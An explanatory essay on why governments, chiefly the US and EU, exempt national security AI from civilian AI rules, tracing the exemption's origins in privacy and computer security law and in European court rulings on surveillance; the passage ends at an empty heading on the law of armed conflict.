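# Why governments apply separate AI principles to national security and civilian uses

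## What are the two sets of principles, and where does the line run?

AI principles are short, general statements of how people should build and use artificial intelligence, for example that a system should be fair, traceable or under human control. Many governments have two sets. One covers civilian ministries and often the private sector. The other covers the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and any other bodies the government treats as part of national security.

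Separate AI principles for national security appeared soon after the first general ones. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published the first internationally agreed set in 2019, according to the Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*. The US Department of Defense (called the Department of War in presidential documents of 2026) adopted ethical principles in February 2020. By June, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, had published an ethics framework for them. Principles for the rest of the federal government followed in December, in Executive Order 13960.

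### From principle to policy to binding law

A principle alone rarely requires anyone to do anything specific. "AI should be accountable" doesn't specify who checks, when, or what happens if they find a problem. A policy sets those details for officials under the issuer's authority, while a binding law sets them for everyone it covers, and courts or regulators can enforce it.

American civilian agencies work mainly under *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, a policy from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies. It sets minimum practices for high-impact uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. An agency must test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor the results and, when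 appropriate, give the people affected a human review and a chance to appeal. An agency that does not comply must stop using the AI unless its chief AI officer has waived the requirement in writing.

That is much firmer than a principle. But OMB specified that the memorandum "does not create rights or obligations for the public", so someone harmed by a badly tested system has no claim under the memorandum itself. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the June order on AI in national security, ends with a similar disclaimer.

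The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding law. Companies that break its bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

Legal force also affects how easily a rule can be removed. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a presidential memorandum known as NSM-25. The accompanying *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), from the Executive Office of the President, barred national security agencies from using AI to infer a person's emotional state, except for lawful and justified reasons such as the health of consenting staff. President Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" with one sentence of NSPM-11. The AI Act also bans emotion inference in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety reasons. Changing the Act's list of bans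 requires a legislative proposal and the agreement of both the European Parliament and the Council. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) went through this process to add a ban on AI that produces fake intimate images of real people without their consent.

Most AI rules are not legally binding. Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that governments, with the exception of the EU, have mostly produced ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found that only 22 percent of the provisions they identified on general-purpose AI were in binding law.

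### What governments count as national security

Weapons, military command and espionage are the easy cases. Policing and border control are harder, and here the European and American answers come apart.

The EU's Court of Justice defines national security as the state's interest in protecting its essential functions and society's most basic interests, above all against acts that could seriously destabilise the country. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) draws on the Court's case law to place terrorism inside that definition and road safety and the administration of justice outside it. The Court has also held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. Ordinary police work, including work to prevent threats to public security, therefore stays under the AI Act, as do the EU's police and border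 agencies, Europol and Frontex. Police work and national security still overlap, since terrorism is both a crime that police investigate and a threat to the state. A contributor to Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, expects national security and public security to be hard to tell apart in practice.

The American category is looser. The White House's NSPM-11 defines a "national security enterprise" as the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, and other agencies that use national security systems "or otherwise serve a national security role". The last phrase could cover many agencies. The memorandum's addressees include the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI.

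In the United States, both the security and the civilian rules have covered border control. The 2024 framework for security agencies treated sorting people into immigration categories, and labelling someone a suspected terrorist, as high-impact uses. M-25-21, which covers civilian uses, lists risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking entry or asylum as high-impact. Which rules applied to a given screening tool depended on the computer system it ran in. This is one of the three ways governments have drawn the line between security and civilian uses.

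### Drawing the line by institution, by system or by purpose

A line by institution exempts everything a named body does. OMB's M-25-21 draws several such lines. It exempts the intelligence agencies from the minimum practices, and exempts both them and the Pentagon from publishing an AI use inventory, the annual list of AI systems that other agencies must post on their websites. Such a line is easy to apply, because it is clear who works for the Pentagon, but it is crude, because defence ministries also run canteens, schools and hospitals.

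A line by system looks at the computer system of which the AI is a part. The American version is the "national security system" test, a definition that Congress wrote for computer security and that AI policy later borrowed. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents*, an information system that an agency (or a contractor on its behalf) uses or operates is a national security system if its function, operation or use:

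- involves intelligence activities;
- involves cryptologic activities related to national security, such as code-making and code-breaking;
- involves command and control of military forces;
- involves equipment that forms an integral part of a weapon; or
- is critical to the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions.

A system also qualifies, whatever it does, if procedures for classified information protect it at all times. Congress excluded systems for routine administrative and business applications, such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management. This exclusion applies only to the last of the five criteria, which covers mission-critical systems. A logistics system therefore still qualifies if it has that constant protection or involves intelligence activities.

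This test is more precise than a list of institutions, and it can cover a classified system in a civilian agency such as the Department of Energy. But someone has to decide whether each system qualifies, and agencies do not always agree. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), a cybersecurity order issued a week after NSPM-11, set up a working group to determine which systems in civilian agencies count. For cybersecurity purposes, it also widened the category to include two groups of systems for which the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence are responsible. M-25-21 uses only the test above. NSPM-11 uses the term "national security systems" without defining it, so it is somewhat unclear which version should govern AI.

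A line drawn by purpose depends on what the AI is used for, regardless of who owns it or which network it runs on. The AI Act excludes systems sold, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of entity is involved. It can therefore exclude a private contractor's intelligence work for a state and still cover a soldier's use of AI for a civilian job. The weakness of this approach is that a system can have several purposes, and these can change. For example, the same camera software can be used to look for spies one day and shoplifters the next.

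### A payroll model in a defence ministry

Suppose a defence ministry uses an AI model to decide which of its civilian clerks receive bonuses. The model runs on an unclassified network and has nothing to do with weapons.

Under a line by institution the model is exempt from the civilian rules, because a defence ministry operates it. Nothing else about it matters.

Under the American system test, the model counts as civilian because it meets none of the first four criteria, Congress excluded payroll from the fifth, and the network is not classified. The civilian rules for it are quite strict, since OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for decisions about federal employees' pay.

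The model is probably covered under the European purpose test too, though this is less certain. If the ministry bought a product that the vendor also sells to hospitals, the system does not serve defence exclusively and the seller has to comply with the Act. If the ministry built the model solely for its own staff, a lawyer could argue that paying the people who run an army is a defence purpose. The European Commission looks at how a system is used rather than who uses it, which weakens that argument, and eucrim notes that the Commission's guidelines favour a narrow reading of the exclusions. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

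Payroll clerks at an intelligence agency with a secret staff list do the same job as payroll clerks elsewhere. But if procedures for classified information protect their payroll system at all times, it is a national security system under American law, and the exclusion for payroll systems does not apply.

The American rules are messier than these pure cases because M-25-21 draws lines by both institution and system. A Pentagon bonus model on an unclassified network must have testing, an impact assessment and a way to appeal. If the Pentagon waives one of those practices, it must publish a summary of the waiver as far as the law allows. But it does not have to list the model in a public inventory, so the clerks may have no easy way to learn that the model exists. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), which gives separate instructions for inventories, also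 mixes the two approaches. It excludes AI that is a component of a national security system, and all AI within the intelligence community, whatever system it runs on.

### Carve-outs and separate regimes

A carve-out is a clause that exempts national security or defence uses from a general rule. A separate regime is a different set of rules, with its own safeguards, for the exempted uses. People tend to confuse the two, but it matters a great deal whether a government has written both.

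M-25-21 excludes AI "used as a component of a National Security System" in a single sentence. In a footnote, OMB pointed agencies to other policies, including the intelligence community's ethics principles and Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons. For the memorandum's first fourteen months, a full separate regime governed the excluded systems. The Executive Office of the President had stated in its 2024 framework that all federal AI use fell under either the civilian memorandum and its successors or the framework itself. The framework would have given the secret-agency clerks in the example some protection, because it required agencies to notify staff when AI informed an adverse employment decision and to offer a way to dispute it where practicable. NSPM-11 removed the framework and gave officials 90 days to issue a new policy for AI in national security systems,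 which should match the civilian requirements "to the extent appropriate".

The EU's AI Act excludes national security and military uses, and the EU has no separate AI rules for them. National security is the member states' responsibility, and the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, treats public international law as the more appropriate framework for military uses. Each member state's law therefore determines whether any AI-specific safeguard applies to its intelligence agencies.

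The main documents, including a 2024 treaty from the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation based in Strasbourg, are these:

| Document | Date | Issuer | Legal force | Side of the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Principles | 2019 | OECD | Non-binding | General, mainly civilian |
| Ethical Principles for AI | February 2020 | US Department of Defense | Department policy | Security |
| AI Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community | June 2020 | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Guidance | Security |
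| Executive Order 13960 | December 2020 | US President | Binds agencies | Civilian |
| Directive 3000.09 (current version) | January 2023 | US Department of Defense | Binds the department | Security |
| AI Act | June 2024, amended July 2026 | European Parliament and Council | Binding law | Civilian |
| Framework Convention on AI | 2024 | Council of Europe | Treaty, binds states that ratify | Civilian |
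| NSM-25 and its framework | October 2024, rescinded June 2026 | Executive Office of the President | Bound agencies | Security |
| M-25-21 | April 2025 | OMB | Binds agencies | Civilian |
| NSPM-11 | June 2026 | White House | Binds agencies | Security |

### Who checks

Oversight means checking by someone other than the system's user. There are five kinds, and a national security system may have some but not others.

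Internal oversight comes from people in the same agency, while independent oversight comes from an outside body with its own powers, such as the national market surveillance authorities that enforce the AI Act. M-25-21 requires an "independent" reviewer for each impact assessment, but this is still internal oversight, because the reviewer works for the agency and only has to have had no part in developing the system. An American inspector general falls in between, as an auditor who works inside a department but also reports to Congress.

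Parliaments, their committees and their auditors provide legislative oversight. In its annual defence bill for 2024, for example, Congress required the Pentagon to set up processes for assessing whether its use of AI is ethical and responsible. Courts provide judicial oversight, either afterwards, when someone sues, or beforehand. Under the AI Act, police need prior authorisation from a judge or an independent administrative authority to use live facial recognition in public places. Public oversight depends on governments publishing information such as inventories and waiver summaries, because journalists, researchers and the people affected cannot question a system they have never heard of.

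### How common the division is

The United States and the EU are not unusual. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, Schwab and colleagues searched official texts for the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models. They excluded every instrument on defence or national security. The jurisdictions were India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in Asia; Israel and the United Arab Emirates in the Middle East; Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa in Africa; Brazil, Chile and Peru in Latin America; France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the EU in Europe; and Canada and Australia.

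The researchers gave two reasons. First, carve-outs like the AI Act's recur across the sample, so AI in these fields comes under a separate legal regime. Second, governments often do not publish the instruments that make up that regime, which made the method unworkable there. When a complete search for a civilian rule turned up nothing, they recorded "confirmed absence" as a finding. For defence, nobody outside the government can tell an unpublished rule from one that does not exist, so any count would have been too low by an unknown amount.

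The mapping is decent evidence that the division is widespread, since the researchers read the primary texts in countries with very different legal traditions. It is weaker evidence of how widespread the division is, because they did not report how many of the twenty have an exemption or how each one draws the line. The Atlantic Council compared the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, China, Singapore and several international bodies, and reached the compatible conclusion that the most wide-ranging and robust civil frameworks specifically exclude military and related uses.

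## Where did the exception for national security come from?

Governments exempted national security from their general rules long before they wrote AI principles. The pattern comes mostly from privacy law, which gives people rights over the information others hold about them, and computer security law, which governs how agencies protect their computers. In the United States, computer security law grew out of rules on how agencies bought computers, and the test for a "national security system" comes from a 1981 dispute over the Pentagon's computer purchases.

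AI policy took its definition of the exempt systems directly from computer security law. Privacy law had a looser influence, mostly through a drafting technique and several decades of court rulings on how broadly a government can use it.

### Privacy law

The US Privacy Act of 1974 lets people see and correct the records that federal agencies keep on them, but Congress allowed exemptions from the start. According to the Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act* (2020), the CIA can exempt any of its record systems from most of the Act, and agencies whose main job is criminal law enforcement can do the same for their criminal files. Other agencies have a narrower exemption for properly classified records. The Department of Agriculture's guide, *Privacy Act Exemptions*, lists this exemption, so it is not limited to intelligence agencies.

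To claim an exemption, an agency has to issue a rule, give public notice and state its reasons. Even under the broadest exemption, the CIA must publish a description of each record system, control who outside the agency sees the records and, with some exceptions, keep no files on how Americans exercise their right to free speech.

When an agency exempts its records, people lose the ability to check them, even for the errors they would most want to correct. A federal court in Virginia held in 2004 that people had at most an "inchoate right" under the Act, and that this right ended once the agency used its power to exempt. In 2007, a court in Ohio let the Department of Homeland Security withhold a woman's records because, according to the Department of Justice, they showed that she was considered "a lookout and/or a suspected terrorist".

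When Congress required warrants for police wiretaps in 1968, it added that the statute did not limit the president's constitutional power to protect the country, and presidents used that power to tap phones without warrants. In the mid-1970s, a Senate committee under Frank Church revealed how the FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had spied on activists and other Americans. Congress then repealed the 1968 disclaimer and passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA).

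Under FISA, the government normally needs an order from a special court before it wiretaps someone inside the United States for foreign intelligence. The Chief Justice picks the court's judges from the ordinary federal courts. The government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, whereas a police wiretap requires probable cause of a crime. It must also follow "minimisation" procedures, which limit what it keeps and shares about Americans. The court sits in secret and usually hears only the government, and most targets never learn about the order. These safeguards are weaker in several respects than those for criminal wiretaps, but they replaced an exclusion with no safeguards.

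The first international privacy rules set only vague limits on national security exceptions. In its privacy Guidelines of 1980, the OECD accepted exceptions for national sovereignty, national security and public policy, but said governments should keep them "as few as possible" and tell the public about them. The OECD (2013) kept both conditions when it revised the Guidelines. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Exemptions under international instruments* describes them as general criteria to guide national policies. A government that exempts its whole intelligence service in a published statute has told the public, and can reasonably argue that a single exception meets the other condition too.

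The Council of Europe's Convention 108 of 1981, the first binding international treaty on data protection, had a stricter test. Article 9 let states depart from its main principles for state security, but only if domestic law provided for the departure and it was "a necessary measure in a democratic society". This gave judges a standard to apply. But Article 3 let a state declare that it would not apply the Convention to whole categories of personal data files, so a government could avoid the test altogether.

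The European Union exempted national security by limiting the scope of its data protection laws. Article 3 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive excluded state security, defence, public security and criminal law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the Directive in 2018, does not apply to activities outside the scope of EU law, and its preamble gives national security as an example.

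Under an exception, the general rule still applies and the government must justify each departure from it, whereas a scope clause keeps the rule from applying at all, so there is nothing to justify. The AI Act excludes national security through a scope clause. The GDPR has both a scope clause and an exception, Article 23, which lets states restrict people's rights for national security if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. The EU's judges later gave considerable weight to this overlap.

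Britain's Data Protection Act 1998 exempted personal data from most of its provisions if national security required it. A cabinet minister could sign a certificate that the exemption was necessary, which counted in court as "conclusive evidence" of that fact. The certificate could describe the data in general terms and cover data that nobody had collected yet. The only direct way to challenge it was to appeal to a special panel of the Information Tribunal, which could quash the certificate if the minister had lacked reasonable grounds for issuing it.

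### Computer security law

The Brooks Act of 1965 put the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, in charge of the American government's computer purchases. In 1981 Congress exempted some of the Pentagon's purchases through the Warner Amendment, named after Senator John Warner. The United States Code's *Law inapplicable to the procurement of automatic data processing* lists the five uses that qualified, the same five that define a national security system today. The amendment dealt only with purchasing, not with whether computers were secure or used fairly.

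Within months, there was disagreement and some confusion within the Pentagon over what the exemption covered. *Agreement Needed on DOD Guidelines for Exempting Certain ADP Equipment* (1982), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, describes how the Pentagon's components proposed to apply it. The Army and the Navy wanted to exempt systems closely tied to mobilisation and combat readiness, a category that could include much of an army's work. The NSA, which had some of the most sensitive computers in the country, planned to keep buying under the old procedures. One project listed under command and control was an improved passenger reservation system for the Military Airlift Command.

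The auditors also worried about who would settle doubtful cases. The Pentagon's guidelines gave that job to one of its own under secretaries. GAO recommended that the Pentagon reach a formal agreement with OMB and GSA on its guidelines, and that OMB monitor how the Pentagon applied them. The working group under NSPM-12 took up a similar question forty-four years later.

GAO's *ADP Procurement* (1986) found that the exemption had not helped the Pentagon acquire computers faster. The 141 purchases made under the amendment by then had not attracted significantly more or less competition either. Congress kept the exemption anyway.

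In the next dispute, the security agencies instead extended their reach into civilian computing. President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145) in September 1984. According to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), the directive created a committee that could set policy for systems that handled classified or "other sensitive information". Of its 22 voting members, 12 came from defence and intelligence agencies. An assistant secretary of defense chaired the committee, and the director of the NSA carried out its policy as "National Manager".

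There was a real case for this. GAO had surveyed 25 computer systems at 17 civilian agencies and found all of them vulnerable to abuse, fraud and error. Pentagon officials told Congress that the NSA had the expertise and that nobody was coordinating security for civilian systems, which seems to have been true.

The objections were mostly about power. Representative Jack Brooks, who wrote the Brooks Act, complained that the NSA tended to "classify everything". GAO's witnesses pointed out that nobody had defined "sensitive" information. Dan Glickman, who chaired the subcommittee, argued more generally that the executive branch may avoid public notice requirements and congressional oversight by labeling a regulation a national security directive. His argument applies equally to later presidential memoranda on AI.

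In October 1986 the National Security Adviser, John Poindexter, went further and ordered all federal departments and agencies to implement a new category of protected information at once, in *Policy for Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information*. How far he meant the directive to reach is disputed. *Computer Security Act of 1987*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, describes it as extending the NSA's authority to computers outside government. The House committee recorded only a concern that it could have reached the government's contractors. Poindexter's successor, Frank Carlucci, withdrew the directive in March 1987 after negotiating with the committees handling Glickman's bill.

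That bill became the Computer Security Act of 1987. Congress made the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency soon renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), responsible for the security standards of ordinary federal systems. The bureau had to draw on the NSA's technical guidelines, but only where it judged them consistent with those systems' needs. The Scientist's *Law Sets Up Nonmilitary Data Rules* presented the law as taking these decisions away from the military.

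Congress also excluded from the civilian standards any system that the Warner Amendment or a similar provision of the Paperwork Reduction Act already exempted, and any system that procedures for classified information protected at all times. This division kept civilian standard-setters away from weapons and intelligence, and also kept the NSA from running the computers of civilian agencies such as the Department of Health.

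In 1996 Congress repealed the Brooks Act. Nextgov's *DOD loses bid to expand exemptions* (1996) reported that the Pentagon kept the exemptions the Warner Amendment had given it but failed to widen them under the replacement law. Congress also turned what had been a list of purchases exempt from one statute into a definition of "national security systems", as the United States Code's *2018 US Code* (2018) records. This change was more lasting because later drafters could use the named category for other purposes.

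Congress defined national security systems in the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 (FISMA). The definition, as printed in the United States Code (2011), covers systems that any agency or its contractors use or operate, whereas the Warner Amendment covered only the Pentagon's purchases. Congress also included the 1987 test for classified systems, in almost the same words. In 2014 it replaced the statute and moved the definition to its present place in Title 44, where it was when the AI rules adopted it.

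| Year | Rule | Exempt systems | General rule they escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Warner Amendment | Pentagon purchases for five security uses | Central control of computer buying |
| 1987 | Computer Security Act | The same uses, plus constantly protected classified systems | Civilian security standards |
| 1996 | Information Technology Management Reform Act | Federal systems with the five uses | Much of the central management of technology |
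| 2002 | FISMA | Systems of any agency or contractor with the five uses, plus classified systems | NIST's security standards |
| 2025 | M-25-21 | The same as under FISMA | Minimum practices for high-impact AI |

This history explains the strange position of payroll clerks at a secret agency. The exclusion for payroll and other routine business comes from the purchasing law of 1981. GAO thought in 1982 that even an intelligence agency had to buy its routine finance systems under the ordinary rules. The classified test comes from the security law of 1987, which had no such exclusion for classified systems. Constant classification is a sensible test of which computers need the strongest protection from spies, whatever those computers do, but a much less sensible test of whether the staff need protection from a faulty algorithm.

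The exempt systems did get their own security rules. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush replaced NSDD-145 with a directive limited to national security systems. Under it, an interagency committee writes the standards for these systems and the NSA's director manages the programme. NIST explained the new division of labour to agencies in a bulletin. FISMA also makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting its national security systems. But these rules are about protecting systems and their secrets from intruders. They don't govern how a system affects the people whose data it processes, so when policymakers borrowed the category for AI, they needed a new, separate set of rules for national security systems.

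### How the courts tested the privacy exceptions

The computer security exemptions seldom came before judges, since hardly anyone outside government had a reason to sue over them, but the privacy exceptions did, especially in Europe. The two relevant courts are the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which applies the European Convention on Human Rights to members of the Council of Europe, and the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which interprets EU law. The Convention does not exclude national security from its scope. Article 8 protects private life and correspondence, and allows a government to interfere with them only if doing so has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society for one of several aims, including national security.

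The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978) was the first big test. A 1968 German law let the intelligence services open mail and listen to telephone calls, and barred the people affected from challenging this in court. Five lawyers complained that the state might never tell them if it had watched them. The German government replied that it had never put any of the five under surveillance, but the Court heard the case anyway. It reasoned that if only people who could prove they had been watched were able to complain, the state could remove a right by keeping its violation secret.

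On the substance, the judges accepted that democracies facing espionage and terrorism need some secret surveillance. But they held that the exception for national security "is to be narrowly interpreted", and that any such system must have "adequate and effective guarantees against abuse". They then went through the German guarantees one by one:

- The services needed factual grounds for suspecting someone of certain serious crimes, and had to show that other methods would fail or be much harder.
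- The head of a service had to apply in writing, and a minister had to decide personally.
- An order lasted three months at most, and the service had to apply again to renew it.
- An official qualified to be a judge screened the material and destroyed whatever was irrelevant.
- Five members of parliament, including the opposition, received a report at least every six months.
- An independent three-member commission received a monthly account and could stop any measure it found illegal or unnecessary.

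In *Klass*, the European Court of Human Rights thought it desirable in principle to put a judge in charge of supervising surveillance, but found Germany's arrangements sufficient. It found no breach of the Convention, as it later recalled in *Weber and Saravia v. Germany*, so Germany kept its law. Germany also kept a duty, imposed by its own Constitutional Court in 1970, to notify people afterwards once this would no longer defeat the purpose of the surveillance. The reasoning in *Klass* had more influence than the result, because a government defending secret surveillance before the Court now had to show its safeguards.

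Britain's ministerial certificates were tested in 2001. Norman Baker, a member of parliament, had asked the Security Service (MI5) in July 2000 for any data it held on him. He then received an anonymous letter, supposedly from someone at MI5, claiming that the service had a file on him because of his environmental campaigning. MI5 replied that it had nothing on him in its records on staff, building cameras or commercial contracts. It said any other data would be exempt, and it would neither confirm nor deny that it held any. It relied on a certificate that the Home Secretary, Jack Straw, had signed ten days after Baker's request.

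In *Norman Baker MP v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, the Information Tribunal quashed the certificate because it let MI5 answer everyone with "neither confirm nor deny" without considering whether a straight answer would do harm. The panel accepted that MI5 could give that answer when a straight one would do harm. Both sides agreed that MI5 held some personal data it could safely release, and the government had offered no evidence that considering requests individually would be a great burden. The panel also gave little weight to the argument that people could complain to a different body, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal.

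The new Home Secretary, David Blunkett, announced a replacement certificate that took account of the ruling (Hansard, *HC Deb 19 December 2001 vol 377 cc491-2W*, 2001). It required MI5 to consider each request before relying on the exemption. Baker received some data in April 2002, along with a refusal to confirm or deny that there was more.

Under the new certificate, the journalist Peter Hitchens asked MI5 for any files from his years as a student Marxist in the early 1970s. He received almost the same answer that Baker had originally received. When he appealed, the Information Tribunal conceded in *Peter Hitchens v Secretary of State for the Home Department* that the revised certificate would in practice probably have "exactly the same effect" as the one it had quashed.

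The reason was that if MI5 tells harmless people it has no file on them, its refusal to answer anyone else suggests that it does have a file on that person. The panel doubted that this could justify silence in every case, but it tried and failed to define the cases in which an answer would be safe. It upheld the certificate in 2003, mainly because Hitchens could complain about an unjustified refusal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. The panel had given this safeguard little weight in *Baker*, although the certificate in that case had not required MI5 to consider anything at all.

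The EU's scope clause was a harder obstacle because it seemed to leave the Luxembourg court with nothing to review. In *Privacy International*, a British campaign group challenged orders that made telephone and internet companies hand over bulk communications data to the intelligence agencies. These data show who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. *La Quadrature du Net* and the cases joined to it concerned French and Belgian laws that made companies store such data about all their customers. The governments argued that this was national security work and therefore outside the scope of EU law. Thirteen states intervened in their support, as the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* records.

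The Court of Justice disagreed in October 2020. The EU's e-privacy directive regulates how communications companies handle data, including when they store or transmit it on a government's orders. The directive also has a clause that lets states restrict privacy rights for national security, under certain conditions. That clause would be pointless if every measure with a security purpose were already outside the directive. The scope clause therefore covers only what intelligence agencies do themselves, such as tapping a cable without involving a company. European Law Blog's *Bulk data interception/retention judgments of the CJEU* (2020) suggests that the ruling should help close a long debate, and notes that it disappointed the national courts that had asked the questions. The same reasoning may also limit the AI Act's exclusion.

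After deciding that EU law applied, the judges ruled on what it required. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020) reports that a state may not make companies transmit or retain everyone's traffic and location data indiscriminately, even to safeguard national security. SCL's *General retention of data is permitted only for national security concerns* (2020) explains that, as an exception, a state may order general retention when it faces a genuine and serious threat to national security. The order may last only as long as is strictly necessary, but the state may extend it if the threat continues. A court or an independent body must be able to review the order.

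The practical results varied. Britain had already replaced the power in question and was about to leave EU law, so the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's 2021 declaration that the old regime was unlawful mostly concerned past conduct. Belgium's Constitutional Court struck down the Belgian retention law, and parliament had to write another. France's highest administrative court found the terrorist threat serious enough to justify general retention, provided that the government reassessed the threat regularly, so the French exception could last indefinitely if the threat persists.

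*Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021) dealt with the agencies' own interception. After Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, campaign groups and journalists challenged Britain's practice of collecting communications in bulk from cables and searching them later. The safeguards in *Klass* depended heavily on having a suspect, and bulk collection starts without one. The Strasbourg court did not ban the practice, but it required "end-to-end safeguards" in place of individual suspicion: an independent body must authorise the interception at the start, necessity and proportionality must be assessed at each stage, and the operation must be supervised throughout and independently reviewed afterwards.

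The British system had good supervision and a tribunal that anyone could approach, but it failed in three respects. A minister, not an independent body, approved the warrants. The applications did not describe the kinds of search terms the agency would use. And analysts could search with terms linked to an identifiable person without prior approval inside the agency. The Court found breaches of the rights to privacy and free expression, but a majority accepted the rules on receiving intelligence from foreign partners. The government had again changed the law before the ruling, as the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 already required judicial commissioners to approve a minister's warrants.

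### Do exclusions turn into separate regimes?

Governments seem to exclude national security entirely at first and later write special rules and safeguards for it, but this pattern may not be reliable. If it were, the gaps in AI policy would be less worrying, because governments could be expected to fill them in time.

There is decent evidence that blanket exceptions for national security tend to give way to dedicated rules and oversight. In the United States, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) replaced a bare disclaimer in wiretapping law with oversight by a special court. Britain created a separate data protection regime for its intelligence services in Part 4 of the Data Protection Act 2018. The clearest case in a treaty is the modernised Convention 108, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2018. States can no longer exclude whole categories of data from the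 treaty by declaration. Article 11 lets them exempt national security and defence from several provisions, including some of the powers of the data protection regulator. But any exception must be lawful, necessary and proportionate, and processing for security purposes must remain subject to "independent and effective review and supervision" under national law. The treaty needed 38 ratifications to take effect and was still short of that number in early 2025.

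In December 2022, OECD members and the EU adopted a declaration on government access to personal data held by private companies, covering both law enforcement and national security. In 1980 the OECD had asked only that exceptions be few and public. The declaration sets out seven principles, on legal basis, legitimate aims, prior approval, data handling, transparency, oversight and redress. It is not binding, and because it concerns data obtained from companies, it largely leaves out data that agencies collect directly.

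Other exemptions have lasted. The CIA's exemption from the Privacy Act has stood since 1974. The Warner Amendment's exemption from the purchasing rules lasted longer than the law that set those rules, and it stayed in place after a finding that it saved no time. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive excluded policing and state security in the same clause. In 2016 the EU gave police forces their own data protection directive, but it wrote nothing equivalent for the intelligence services because the treaties leave national security to the member states.

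A separate regime can also protect people less than it appears to. The British certificate changed from a blanket exemption to one with individual consideration, but Hitchens still got practically the same letter. Part 4 of the 2018 Act has its own national security exemption, which can remove many of the rights in the rest of the Part, and ministers can still sign certificates. Safeguards can also weaken. In 2008 Congress added a programme to FISA for targeting foreigners abroad, under which the court approves general procedures each year instead of ruling on each target.

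So it is too strong to say that exclusions tend to turn into something better. In most of the cases where one did, an outsider had forced the change: a Senate committee with access to the files, a tribunal with the power to quash a certificate, or a court willing to hear people who could not prove that anyone had spied on them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups to the programme that Congress had added to FISA. It did not decide whether the surveillance was lawful, because the challengers could not show that the government was certain to intercept their communications. The five German lawyers in *Klass* could not show that either, and the government had said that it had never watched them, but the European Court of Human Rights still heard their case.

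## What reasons do governments give for separate principles, and do they hold?

Governments give six main reasons for keeping national security AI under separate principles: legal competence, the law of armed conflict, secrecy, the nature of the work, speed, and trust. Each has some merit, but can justify treating security agencies differently without justifying an exemption. A government could exclude security uses from the general rules altogether, keep the rules but change particular requirements, or keep the requirements and let agencies report on them in confidence. Exclusion needs the strongest justification because it also removes safeguards unrelated to the reason given.

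### Legal competence

The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it the power, and the treaties leave national security to the states. The AI Act's preamble, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, gives this as a reason for excluding both military and national security uses. On this view, even a sensible EU rule on how French intelligence tests its AI would be unlawful.

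Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) argues that the exclusion conflicts with earlier EU case law. In the 2020 data retention cases, the Court of Justice held that a security purpose did not by itself exempt companies from EU law. The AI Act's exclusion can also cover private contractors. Defenders can reply that a legislature may regulate less than it has the power to. That is true, but the treaties then do not explain why legislators chose the broader exclusion.

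Competence also determines only who should write the rules. The treaties allow France or Germany to set AI rules for their own intelligence agencies. Some EU law also still applies to the agencies' systems. Verfassungsblog points out that EU data protection law covers many AI systems that process the personal data of people in the EU, because case law also limits the security exclusions in data protection law.

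In the United States, the argument starts from the president's command of the armed forces. The White House presented NSPM-11 as a way of "safeguarding the constitutional chain of command". This argument is much weaker for separate principles within the executive branch than it would be against a court or congressional committee that tried to direct a military operation. The president supervises both the Pentagon and OMB and can give them the same instructions. In NSPM-11, the president even told OMB's director to help write the new AI policy for national security systems, with the Committee on National Security Systems, the interagency body that sets security standards for those systems.

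### The law of armed conflict

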